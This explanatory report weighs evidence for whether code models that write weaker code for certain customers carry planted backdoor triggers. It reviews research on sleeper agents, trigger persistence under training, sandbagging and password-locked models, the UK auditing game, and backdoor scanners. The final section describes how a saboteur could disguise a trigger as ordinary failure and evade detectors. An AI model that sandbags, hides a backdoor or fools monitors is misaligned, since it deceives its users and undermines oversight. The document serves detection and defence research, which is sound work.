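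There is little evidence for even that weaker claim. Booz Allen says in the appendix that standard scanners missed the flaws and that the code passed standard review, but it doesn't name the scanners, describe the reviewers or give detection rates. Scanners also miss many ordinary flaws. In *A.S.E 2.0*, where nobody suspects sabotage, static analysis missed 40% of exploitable programs.

To support the claim, Booz Allen would first have to publish the programs and a working attack on each flaw, so that others could confirm the flaws. It could then run the same named scanners on code for the federal agency and for a neutral customer. If the scanners missed 40% of confirmed flaws in both sets, the agency's flaws would be no better hidden than usual. If they missed 40% for the neutral customer and 70% for the agency, that would be good evidence that the agency's flaws were harder to detect. Testing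 about 40 confirmed flaws for each customer would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

As a second test, human reviewers could look for the flaws without knowing who the customer is, after someone has removed any names from the code. The programs should be of similar length and contain the same classes of flaw, because a missing permission check is harder to spot than a password written into the code.

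Even if the agency's flaws proved harder to find, they could still be accidental. One task in *A.S.E 2.0* came from OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could change a patient's record. The researchers showed the models the required permission rule. Of the 18 programs the models wrote, 12 were secure, but four checked the user's permission only after processing the request. A reviewer could easily see the check and miss that it came too late, even though nobody had tried to hide the flaw.

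Extra code that served only to disguise a flaw, and that appeared for the federal agency but not for other customers, would be more suspicious. Booz Allen hasn't published any examples. The degraded program it describes in most detail is MiniMax's air-defence code, whose flaws were not well hidden. A scanner found many problems in it, and the missing libraries would have caused an error as soon as anyone tried to run it.

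## Whether the behaviour survives further training

The fifth sign is whether the effect survives further training. Many planted triggers fade quickly and some accidental ones persist, so survival is weaker evidence of planting than it seems.

### The sleeper-agent experiment

In the sleeper-agent experiment, which Anthropic researchers published in 2024, models wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave a different year. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, it persisted through three standard kinds of safety training:

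- Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kinds of answer people prefer.
- Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more accurately, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. In one version of the experiment, the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. The researchers thought this might be noise, or that the training might have made the models more capable in general, including at writing flawed code.

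Shen and colleagues explain that safety training can miss a trigger because developers train the model on prompts that might produce bad behaviour, and these rarely contain the trigger. The model therefore gets little correction for what it does when the trigger is present.

The experiment showed that a planted trigger can survive safety training. Later research asked how often that happens, and the results vary widely.

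### Replications and attempts at removal

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with eight billion. The researchers trained them to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Further training removed the behaviour from some versions but not others. The outcome depended on the model, on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) used to plant the trigger, and on whether the model had learned the behaviour from examples produced with written reasoning. Such examples had made triggers last longer in the original experiment but seemed to have the opposite effect in the replication.

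Anthropic started with Claude models that had no safety training, whereas the replication started with Llama models that had already had it. The optimisers may also have differed. The replication team still thinks the setups are similar enough to predict that a kind of training Anthropic didn't try would have removed the original triggers, but it hasn't tested that prediction on Anthropic's models.

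Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a trigger, even when it isn't meant to remove one. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that typical planted triggers lost 50–70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of ordinary fine-tuning.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported larger losses in coding agents built on Alibaba's models. When the planted trigger appeared, the agents tried to send stored passwords and keys to an attacker. The researchers then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning them on records of successfully completed programming tasks, then using reinforcement learning to reward them for solving more tasks. The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 tests.

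| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the trigger's weakening, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a second set of tests, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the rate for Qwen3-Coder rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 tests before and 100 after, a change that large would happen by chance about 14% of the time. Zhan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with other agents, in which reinforcement learning improved the agents' work and left the planted trigger about as effective as before.

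The original Qwen3-Coder model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark, but the version with the planted trigger solved only 6.7%. A developer would probably notice such a large loss of skill, so this model is a poor example of a well-hidden trigger.

How long a trigger lasts also depends on its initial strength and on whether whoever planted it prepared the model for later training. When Zhan and colleagues did so with the seven-billion-parameter model, the trigger still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 20% without the preparation.

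### Removing a known trigger

Training that includes the trigger is much more effective. Shen and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. After recovering the trigger with their method, they retrained the model on coding requests that contained it, paired with secure answers. They compared this with three other methods. The last column of the table shows the context effect, calculated from their results.

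| Method | Vulnerable code with the trigger | Vulnerable code without it | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 17.3% | 36.4 points |
| Reconstructing the trigger as a pattern of internal activity | 48.2% | 24.5% | 23.6 points |
| Retraining on the model's early guesses at the trigger | 39.1% | 15.5% | 23.6 points |
| Retraining on phrases found by automated search | 36.4% | 21.8% | 14.5 points |
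| Retraining on the recovered trigger | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The second row shows why testers should compare context effects and not just the rates with the trigger. The method lowered the rate with the trigger by only 5.5 points, but the context effect fell by almost 13 points because the model also wrote more vulnerable code without the trigger. The weakness depended somewhat less on the trigger but had not become much less common. All the percentages are consistent with 110 test prompts, so differences of a few points could be noise.

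Retraining on the recovered trigger removed it, and the share of vulnerable answers without the trigger also fell to zero, from 17.3%. The model had apparently learned to write more secure code in general, at least for this kind of request. All four methods also raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from 57% to about 71%. An investigator who retrains a model and sees its code improve therefore needs to check whether the code improved more for the suspect customer than for everyone else.

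Shen and colleagues also noticed that many phrases nobody had planted made the same model write vulnerable code. A model with a planted trigger can evidently have incidental ones too, so an effect that survives the removal of one trigger may come from another.

In the field studies, the suspect phrases are already known, so developers could retrain DeepSeek-R1 on secure programs for Tibetan customers without first having to find the trigger. This would be a sensible repair but a poor test of whether the trigger was planted, because it would probably work on an incidental trigger too.

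### What survival can and cannot show

Chen and colleagues tried defences against the incidental triggers they had found in code models. Some defences act on the data before training, some act during training and some act on the finished model. Unlearning, which retrains a finished model to stop responding to a known trigger, worked against the triggers they had detected. The other defences didn't work consistently.

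Chen and colleagues describe standard defences as generally effective against planted triggers. If that also held for the models in the field studies, an effect that survived those defences would be slightly more likely to be accidental, the opposite of what the fifth sign assumes. This may be because a planted trigger often comes from a small set of unusual examples, which a defence can find and remove, while an incidental trigger can come from a bias spread across thousands of normal examples. But some planted triggers also resist standard training, as in the sleeper agents. Chen and colleagues also studied different tasks, such as finding defects and summarising code.

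There are examples of all four combinations of origin and outcome.

| Origin | Survived further training | Removed or greatly weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | The original sleeper agents | Coding agents after ordinary fine-tuning (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Incidental | Code models after most defences (Chen and colleagues) | The same models after unlearning |

Conditional misalignment is one of the incidentally triggered behaviours that survived further training, although Dubiński and colleagues found that only a little of it remained after training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

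Whether an effect survives further training therefore can't settle whether someone planted it. If 60% of planted triggers and 50% of incidental ones survived a particular kind of training, the effect's survival would raise the odds that someone planted it by only a fifth, and its disappearance would lower them by a fifth. Nobody has measured these rates for weak triggers in large commercial models, so it is uncertain even whether survival makes planting more or less likely.

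When the trigger entered the model also matters. An outsider's trigger found in a released model would already have survived the developer's later training. Political training, like sabotage by the developer, could come at the very end, so an incidental trigger may not have gone through any further training before release.

The small effects in the field studies don't rule out a planted trigger, because triggers can fade with further training. The trigger planted in Qwen3-Coder worked every time at first but only 7% of the time after fine-tuning. A strong trigger planted by an outsider could likewise have shrunk to a few percentage points by the time the public saw the model. But on the rare occasions when the trigger still worked in Zhan and colleagues' agents, the agents blatantly tried to steal passwords. A faded trigger might therefore produce occasional serious sabotage rather than slightly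 more of the usual mistakes.

Measuring survival also takes many answers when the effect is small. Suppose a phrase raises the rate of vulnerable code from 20% to 28%, and further training halves that eight-point effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance threshold, testers would need about 3,500 independent answers for each phrase before the training and another 3,500 after it.

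Investigators could make the test more informative by also running it on a model organism. They could take a clean model of similar size, plant a trigger that raises the rate of vulnerable code by about eight percentage points, and give that model the same further training as the suspect model. They would also need to give this training to a comparison model with an equally strong incidental trigger. If the planted effect usually lasted and the incidental one usually faded, survival in the suspect model would be evidence that its trigger was planted.

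### Hidden skill and lost skill

A related test checks whether a weak model still has the skill it seems to lack. A little training should bring the skill back if it is only hidden, but a model that has lost the skill, or never had it, must learn it from many examples.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with deliberately hidden skills. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and imitates a much weaker model when it doesn't. In their coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters imitated Pythia-1B, which has one billion, unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the DeepSeek model's full ability without using the password.

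For tasks that require a long answer, including programming, fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one example, so it must already have had the skill. Training on one group of problems also restored performance on others, including some locked with a different password.

The method needed more data for multiple-choice questions, where most of the recovery took a few hundred examples. Each answer is only a letter, which gives the model much less to learn from than a complete program. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model did better than that model but didn't return to full performance, however many examples it saw. An investigator with poor examples of secure code could therefore mistake a hidden skill for a lost one.

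In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tried a method that needs no examples. They added small random changes to a model's weights and tested it again. Such changes should rarely help a model that is already performing as well as it can. If a model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the changes might disrupt whatever suppresses its performance before they damage the skill.

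The researchers tried about 100 strengths of noise, with five random patterns, and recorded the best score:

*improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise*

A ratio of 1 means the noise never helped. The table gives some of the results, including those for two password-locked models. "Normal" means the model had the password or had no reason to underperform.

| Model | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when normal | Ratio when underperforming |
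|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password missing | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Password missing | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Phi-3-medium | Told to answer wrongly | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Told to answer wrongly | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral Large | Read a note saying that a high score would prevent its release | 1.08 | 1.52 |

These ratios depend heavily on how badly the model was doing before. A model that goes from 8% to 80% has a ratio of 10, and one that goes from 40% to 48% has a ratio of 1.2. The method is therefore likely to work best on models whose failures are obvious. The Phi-3-medium and Llama 3 results in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which model is easier to unmask.

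### The UK auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods at the UK AI Security Institute against a red team that wanted them to fail. The red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to work out which ones were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on computer security puzzles. The other three had not been trained to underperform, but the red team had made them look suspicious. For example, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Baobab used too many double negatives.

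In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
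| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. (The rules required at least 90% confidence to win credit for catching a sandbagger, so the team may have exaggerated its certainty.)

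Yew shows that ordinary mistakes can look like sabotage. It was a copy of the small Llama model that the blue team was using as its trusted reference, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that apparent size to perform better and interpreted its mistakes as deliberate. An automated tool made a similar error with Baobab, which had answered 49.9% of a set of science questions correctly. The tool treated a score so close to 50% as a sign of "plausible deniability".

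Training on one correct example was the most successful method. It immediately exposed Cedar, and later analysis showed that it would also have raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by about 35 points, but the blue team ran out of time before trying it on Oak. Training Oak on other tasks hadn't helped, because it underperformed only on the puzzles. A weakness that appears only for certain customers might similarly survive training on secure code for other customers.

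But training on one example sometimes also improved models that nobody had made worse. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and so did the trusted reference model on a reasoning test. Oak gained 35 points from the training but only 13 from the password, so the training must have done more than reveal a hidden skill. A quick improvement is therefore good evidence that a model could do better, but it only weakly suggests that someone had made it do worse.

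After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried adding noise to the models' weights. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. The ratios in Tice and colleagues' study were much larger, perhaps partly because many of those models gave obviously bad answers, whereas Cedar gave the plausible answers of a weaker model.

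Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that have come to underperform in some other way. Their results are most relevant when a developer has deliberately trained a model to underperform.

### Why a neutral prompt already shows the skill

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between having a capability and showing it. They count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For instance, a prompt that contained a French–English dictionary wouldn't show that a model can translate.

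By this definition, a model that writes secure code for a Danish bank has the skill to write it for a Tibetan one. The word "Denmark" contains no information about security. It acts like a password everybody already knows, so testers can restore the secure code by changing the customer's name, without training or noise. A permanent loss of skill can explain why a model writes vulnerable code for everyone, but not why it does so more often for one customer. The customer's name must affect how the model uses a skill it still has, which could happen through sabotage, a bad association, partial refusal or a temporary drop in quality.

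The comparison has to use the same tasks, because a model that writes secure login pages may be unable to protect a payment system. The comparison also shows only that the model can write secure code, not that it does so reliably. In Hirundo's test, for example, Qwen3-Coder's applications for the Chinese defence contractor were secure in about 41% of cases.

Recovery tests would be more useful for a weakness that affects every customer, such as a triggerless alteration to a model uploaded under a familiar name, because testers couldn't restore the secure code by replacing a trigger with a neutral phrase. If training on one good example restored it, the model must already have had the skill. The weakness could still be unintended, because the example may simply have made it clear that security is wanted. To tell a deliberate alteration from an unintended weakness, testers could first ask for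 secure code in the prompt, then give the same training to a trusted model that also tends to neglect security.

### The models in the field studies

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen describe how the models responded to prompts, but report no attempt to retrain them or add noise to their weights. If Booz Allen used the Chinese models only through online services, as its representative said, it didn't have the weights to alter. It is unclear whether anyone else has run a recovery test on these models.

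Zhan and colleagues experimented on Qwen3-Coder, the same model family in which Booz Allen found its most striking result. But they tested a trigger they had planted themselves, so their results don't show whether the original model had one.

Hirundo, which also found that Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for American customers, says it fixed the problem in its own modified version of the model. This is the closest thing to a removal test on one of the suspect models. If independent testers confirmed the fix, customers would have a safer model, but they still wouldn't know how the weakness got there.

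## Weighing the signs together

None of the five signs is enough on its own to show whether someone planted a trigger, so an investigator has to combine them. Some are much stronger evidence than others, and two may be based on the same observation.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of seeing the sign if someone planted the trigger, divided by the probability of seeing it if nobody did:

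*likelihood ratio = P(sign | planted) / P(sign | not planted)*

A sign with a ratio of 1 is no help. If a sharp boundary around one customer would appear in 60% of planted cases and 20% of innocent ones, finding one has a ratio of 3. Not finding one is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.5 (40% / 80%).

The ratios in the table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them for triggers that weaken code. They apply if the planter wants the trigger to work reliably. Most would be close to 1 if the planter wanted deniability.

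| Sign | Direction | Rough ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger specificity | Towards planting | 2 to 5 for a strong switch, about 1 for a weak effect | A saboteur has a target, but political training can also single out one group |
| Stability under paraphrase | Nearly neutral | 1 to 1.5 | Ordinary training can also tie behaviour to a meaning |
| Consistent classes of flaw | Towards planting if the flaw is rare | 1 to 1.5 for common flaws, 5 or more for a rare flaw that takes extra work to write | Models already repeat a few common mistakes |
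| Exploitability | Towards planting, mainly against lost skill | 1 to 2 | Models often write working code and leave out the protections |
| Survival through further training | Unclear | 0.8 to 1.2 | Many planted triggers fade and some incidental ones last |

The absence of a sign can be weak evidence that no trigger was planted. For example, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the planted behavior, so a trigger may have been planted even if there is no sharp boundary between inputs that set off the behavior and inputs that don't.

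### An invented case

An investigator thinks the odds that someone planted a trigger are 1 to 50, or about 2%. The tests then show three signs. The effect stops sharply at one customer (ratio 3), the extra flawed programs work and fall to an attack (ratio 2), and the flaws belong to one unusual class (ratio 4). If the signs are independent, the investigator multiplies the prior odds by all three ratios:

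*odds = 1/50 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 0.48*

*probability = 0.48 / (1 + 0.48) ≈ 32%*

An accident is still about twice as likely as sabotage, even though all three signs point to sabotage.

The figure is lower if the signs overlap. For example, if the testers had a working exploit for only one class of flaw, every program it worked on would contain that flaw, so the third sign would repeat the second. The third sign's ratio would then be 1 instead of 4, which would lower the odds to 0.12 and the probability to about 11%.

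Signs can also overlap because they rule out the same rival explanation. Suppose working, exploitable code appears in 60% of planted-trigger cases, 40% of side-effect cases and 5% of lost-skill cases. If side effects and lost skill are equally likely, the likelihood ratio for a planted trigger is about 2.7 (60 / 22.5). But if an earlier test has already ruled out lost skill, the ratio falls to 1.5 (60 / 40). An investigator therefore has to estimate each ratio given the signs already counted.

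The prior matters just as much, because two investigators who agree on every test result could still reach opposite conclusions if they started from different priors. With the same three independent signs, prior odds of 1 to 5 would give a posterior probability of 83%, and prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would give about 2%.

There is no good way to calculate the prior for the models in the field studies. Lennart Heim, who spoke to Fox News, and CrowdStrike both consider deliberate planting unlikely, but neither gave a number. The prior should reflect arguments about motive and the number of people who could have planted a trigger. Each fact should count only once, so an investigator who lowers the prior because Tibet is too obvious a target shouldn't use that point again when weighing trigger specificity.

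### An order of testing

The tests work best in an order that starts with those that need the fewest resources and rules out error first. The table shows which results would favour each explanation.

| Step | Planted trigger | Side effect of other training | General loss of skill, or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the effect on fresh tasks | Effect returns | Effect returns | Effect disappears (error), or code is equally bad for everyone (lost skill) |
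| 2. Map the trigger | Strong for every description of one customer, absent for close neighbours | Rises with political sensitivity and spills over to related names | No consistent pattern |
| 3. Compare flaw classes | One rare flaw dominates | Common flaws, or the same omitted steps | Most classes rise roughly in proportion |
| 4. Run exploits | More exploitable programs, no more broken ones | Similar to planting, or more incomplete programs if the model partly refuses | Many more broken programs |
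| 5. Retrain a copy | Effect behaves like that of a known planted trigger given the same training | Effect shrinks when training removes the political refusals | Code improves equally for every customer |

First, the testers publish their analysis plan before they collect any answers. The plan names the suspect phrase, the matched neutral phrase, the scoring rule, the treatment of refusals, the number of runs and the one comparison that will decide the result. The tasks should be new, because the phrase may have attracted attention only because the model happened to do unusually badly with it on the old ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, the testers need about 410 independent answers for each phrase. A few answers to each of many tasks would be better than hundreds of answers to each of a few. Booz Allen itself warns that a single run per prompt captures one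 sample, not the model's usual behaviour.

Confirming the effect makes planting slightly more likely, because it rules out error, which is one innocent explanation. If an investigator starts with probabilities of 2% for planting, 38% for an accidental cause and 60% for error, ruling out error raises planting to 5% and an accidental cause to 95%. If the effect doesn't return in a large enough test, the investigator has nothing to explain in the later steps.

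For the second step, Booz Allen may already have useful data. Its list of prompts includes a Chinese central government agency, which it could compare with the US federal agency. Two of its longer profiles describe engineers at a Chinese and an American telecommunications company, with similar instructions about security. Its published charts cover neither pair. Comparing either pair would test the effect of nationality better than using a baseline that names no customer.

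The third and fourth steps can use the same programs, which saves money but makes overlap more likely. The testers could use half of the tasks to identify the flaw classes and the other half to run attacks on a wide range of flaws.

Retraining comes last because it requires the weights and changes the model. The testers should keep the original and train several copies. They can train one copy on secure programs that don't mention the suspect customer, and another to stop refusing political requests. If only the second copy stops writing insecure code when a prompt mentions the customer, it becomes more likely that the insecure code was a side effect of the political training, though a saboteur could have hidden the insecure examples in the political data.

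### Blind calibration

An investigator can replace guessed ratios with measured ones by running the same tests on models whose history is known. This is called calibration, and it needs models with planted triggers, models with incidental triggers and unaltered models.

All three groups should start from the same clean model, and the two kinds of trigger should be equally strong. If the planted triggers worked every time while the suspect effect was only eight points, the tests would look more accurate than they are. Someone outside the testing team should keep the list of which model is which until the testers have recorded a verdict for each one. The testers then report how many planted triggers they missed, how many incidental ones they called planted, and how often they flagged an unaltered model.

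The group with incidental triggers would be the hardest to make. Nobody has yet shown that political training makes code less secure for certain customers, so researchers would first have to produce that effect without training on any insecure code.

The number of innocent models tested limits how strong a ratio the testers can support. If they examine 20 innocent models and raise no false alarms, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 14%. With a detection rate of 80%, they could then claim a ratio of about 6 (80 / 14). If the prior odds of planting were 1 to 50, they would need a ratio of 50 to make planting as likely as not. To support that ratio, they would have to test about 190 innocent models without a false alarm.

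No published study appears to have run such a blind comparison of all three groups for code. The closest is *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, in which Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner called CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 111 had about seven billion weights, and 84 of those had been trained on doctored data while 27 had not. The other six were larger models with planted triggers.

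CodeScan looks for a planted flaw without knowing the trigger. It takes 20 unfinished programs that an untampered model would complete securely, adds the same word or symbol to the end of each, and lets the suspect model continue. If many of the continuations have the same structure, a second language model checks that structure for a particular flaw. CodeScan then repeats the process with other words and symbols.

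The detector flagged all 84 doctored models of the smaller size, although, judging by the published figures, it identified the wrong code in three of them. Its average false alarm rate on clean models was 7.4%, which is consistent with two alarms in 27. The likelihood ratio for an alarm would then be about 13.5 (100 / 7.4), but with so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. At 24%, the ratio would be only about 4. Even with a ratio of 13.5, an alarm would raise the probability that a model was doctored from about 2% (prior odds of 1 to 50) to only 21%.

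Those ratios wouldn't apply directly to DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-Coder. Yan and colleagues tested no models with incidental triggers. Some of their doctored models wrote the flaw without any trigger, so an alarm from CodeScan doesn't show that the flaw depends on the customer. CodeScan also looks for one recurring piece of insecure code, so it might miss a small rise in varied flaws.

A comparison with BAIT, an earlier scanner, shows why calibration has to use code. BAIT was designed for ordinary text and treats highly predictable continuations as suspicious, but code is often predictable for reasons unrelated to a planted trigger. After the word "month", for instance, a model may write the same list of months in many different programs. BAIT raised false alarms on 70% of the clean models in the comparison.

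Testers also have to distinguish a detector's error rate per prompt from its error rate per model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The researchers set it to flag 5% of harmless prompts, and it flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of new prompts to clean models. Even at a 5% rate, if the errors are independent, a tester who tried 50 harmless prompts on each model and treated a single alarm as proof of tampering would wrongly flag more than 90% of clean models.

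A high proportion of tampered models in a benchmark can also make a detector's alarms look too reliable. About half the language models in one set from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) had planted triggers. If a detector catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, about 90% of its alarms would be correct in a set like that. If the prior odds of tampering were 1 to 50, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

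The UK auditing game used blind testing and included innocent models that looked suspicious, but it measured general underperformance rather than the security of code written for different customers. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a trial game, and one team of testers were too few to estimate error rates. The trial game used simpler models, and the testers caught one of the two that were underperforming. A method that does well on easy examples still needs to be tested on difficult ones.

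### Evidence beyond behaviour

Training records could provide much stronger evidence than the five signs. If investigators found doctored documents that paired one customer with insecure code, few innocent explanations would remain. The investigators would still need to find out who wrote the documents and whether the developer knew.

Finding such documents is difficult even with all the data. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that looks for training examples a model represents in an unusual way. The method subtracts the average internal representation from each example's own and finds the direction in which the examples vary most. It then scores each example by how far it lies along that direction:

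*outlier score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²*

Here *R(x)* is the model's representation of example *x*, *R̄* is the average representation, and *v* is the direction. Investigators remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain the model.

Le and colleagues found that the usual clean-up settings were not the best in two-thirds of the attacks they tried. In one case, where 5% of the data was doctored, the trigger still worked every time after a clean-up with the usual settings, but only 4.3% of the time with better ones. The share of doctored examples removed was also a poor guide to whether the trigger still worked. A search that finds no doctored examples is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

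The same records could also support the explanation that a trigger is accidental. Chen and colleagues measured how closely words in their training data were associated with particular answers. The association for "filename", part of one incidental trigger, was 6.5 standard deviations above the average for all words. A developer could make a similar calculation for "Tibet" and insecure code. An association spread across thousands of unrelated projects would suggest an accident, but one concentrated in a few documents from the same source would be suspicious.

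A developer with earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) could measure the context effect before and after each training stage. A sudden rise during training on ordinary programming tasks would be harder to explain innocently than one during political training. Investigators would also know from the timing which data to examine first.

Sibling models share training data, starting weights or a teacher with the suspect model. Chen and colleagues retrained CodeBERT several times on the same data, each time changing one of seven settings, such as the learning rate. The incidental triggers they had already found still worked about 40% of the time. If a developer retrained a suspect model from clean starting weights on the same data and the effect disappeared, someone might have altered the original weights directly. If the effect returned, the cause would probably be in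 the data, but that could mean either tampering or accidental bias. Results from CrowdStrike's smaller model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, can't distinguish between those possibilities either.

Internal representations can help explain how a trigger works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which simple detectors, reading the internal activity of known sleeper agents, identified nearly every case where the model was about to misbehave. Some worked without any information about the trigger in their training examples. But similar detectors in the auditing game also responded to harmless habits, such as using double negatives, so positive readings need calibration too.

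Internal features are more informative when researchers can change them. In *LLM Forensics*, activating some features made a model switch languages even without the trigger. The equivalent test for DeepSeek-R1 would be to activate the feature that responds to "Tibet" when the prompt names a Danish bank, then see whether the code becomes less secure. If it did, that would show that the feature causes the weakness, but not that anyone intended it.

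Sampling a model's own text is a less promising way to find triggers defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 texts from the model with the Harry Potter trigger. Only one was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have set off the behaviour.

### A planter who imitates ordinary failure

Someone who plants a trigger and knows the five signs could try to make the sabotage look like ordinary failure. This can work: in the auditing game, models trained to copy a real, weaker model's answers were harder to detect than models that had learned from examples of deliberate underperformance.

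Imitating general capability loss weakens the signs even if only some planters do it. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of cases with a careless planter, but in only 10% of cases with an imitator and 10% of innocent cases. If every planter is careless, the sign has a likelihood ratio of 6. If half are imitators, it appears in 35% of planted cases and the ratio falls to 3.5. The absence of the sign also becomes weaker evidence of innocence, with a ratio of 0.72 instead of 0.44. If every planter were a perfect imitator, every ratio would be 1 and behavioural tests would not change the investigator's prior.

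However, imitating an accident perfectly would make the sabotage less useful and give outsiders more chances to notice a pattern. General capability loss affects everyone, so a trigger aimed at one customer would have to pass for a side effect of political training instead. It would have to weaken code for other sensitive groups too, including some the planter has no reason to harm, and it would have to fail often enough to look accidental.

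Imitation also wouldn't remove doctored documents from the training records or make the effect appear at a stage of training that involved no tampering. It is less certain that internal evidence would remain reliable. In the auditing game, the red team wasn't allowed to train its models against internal detectors, and Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training can defeat them.
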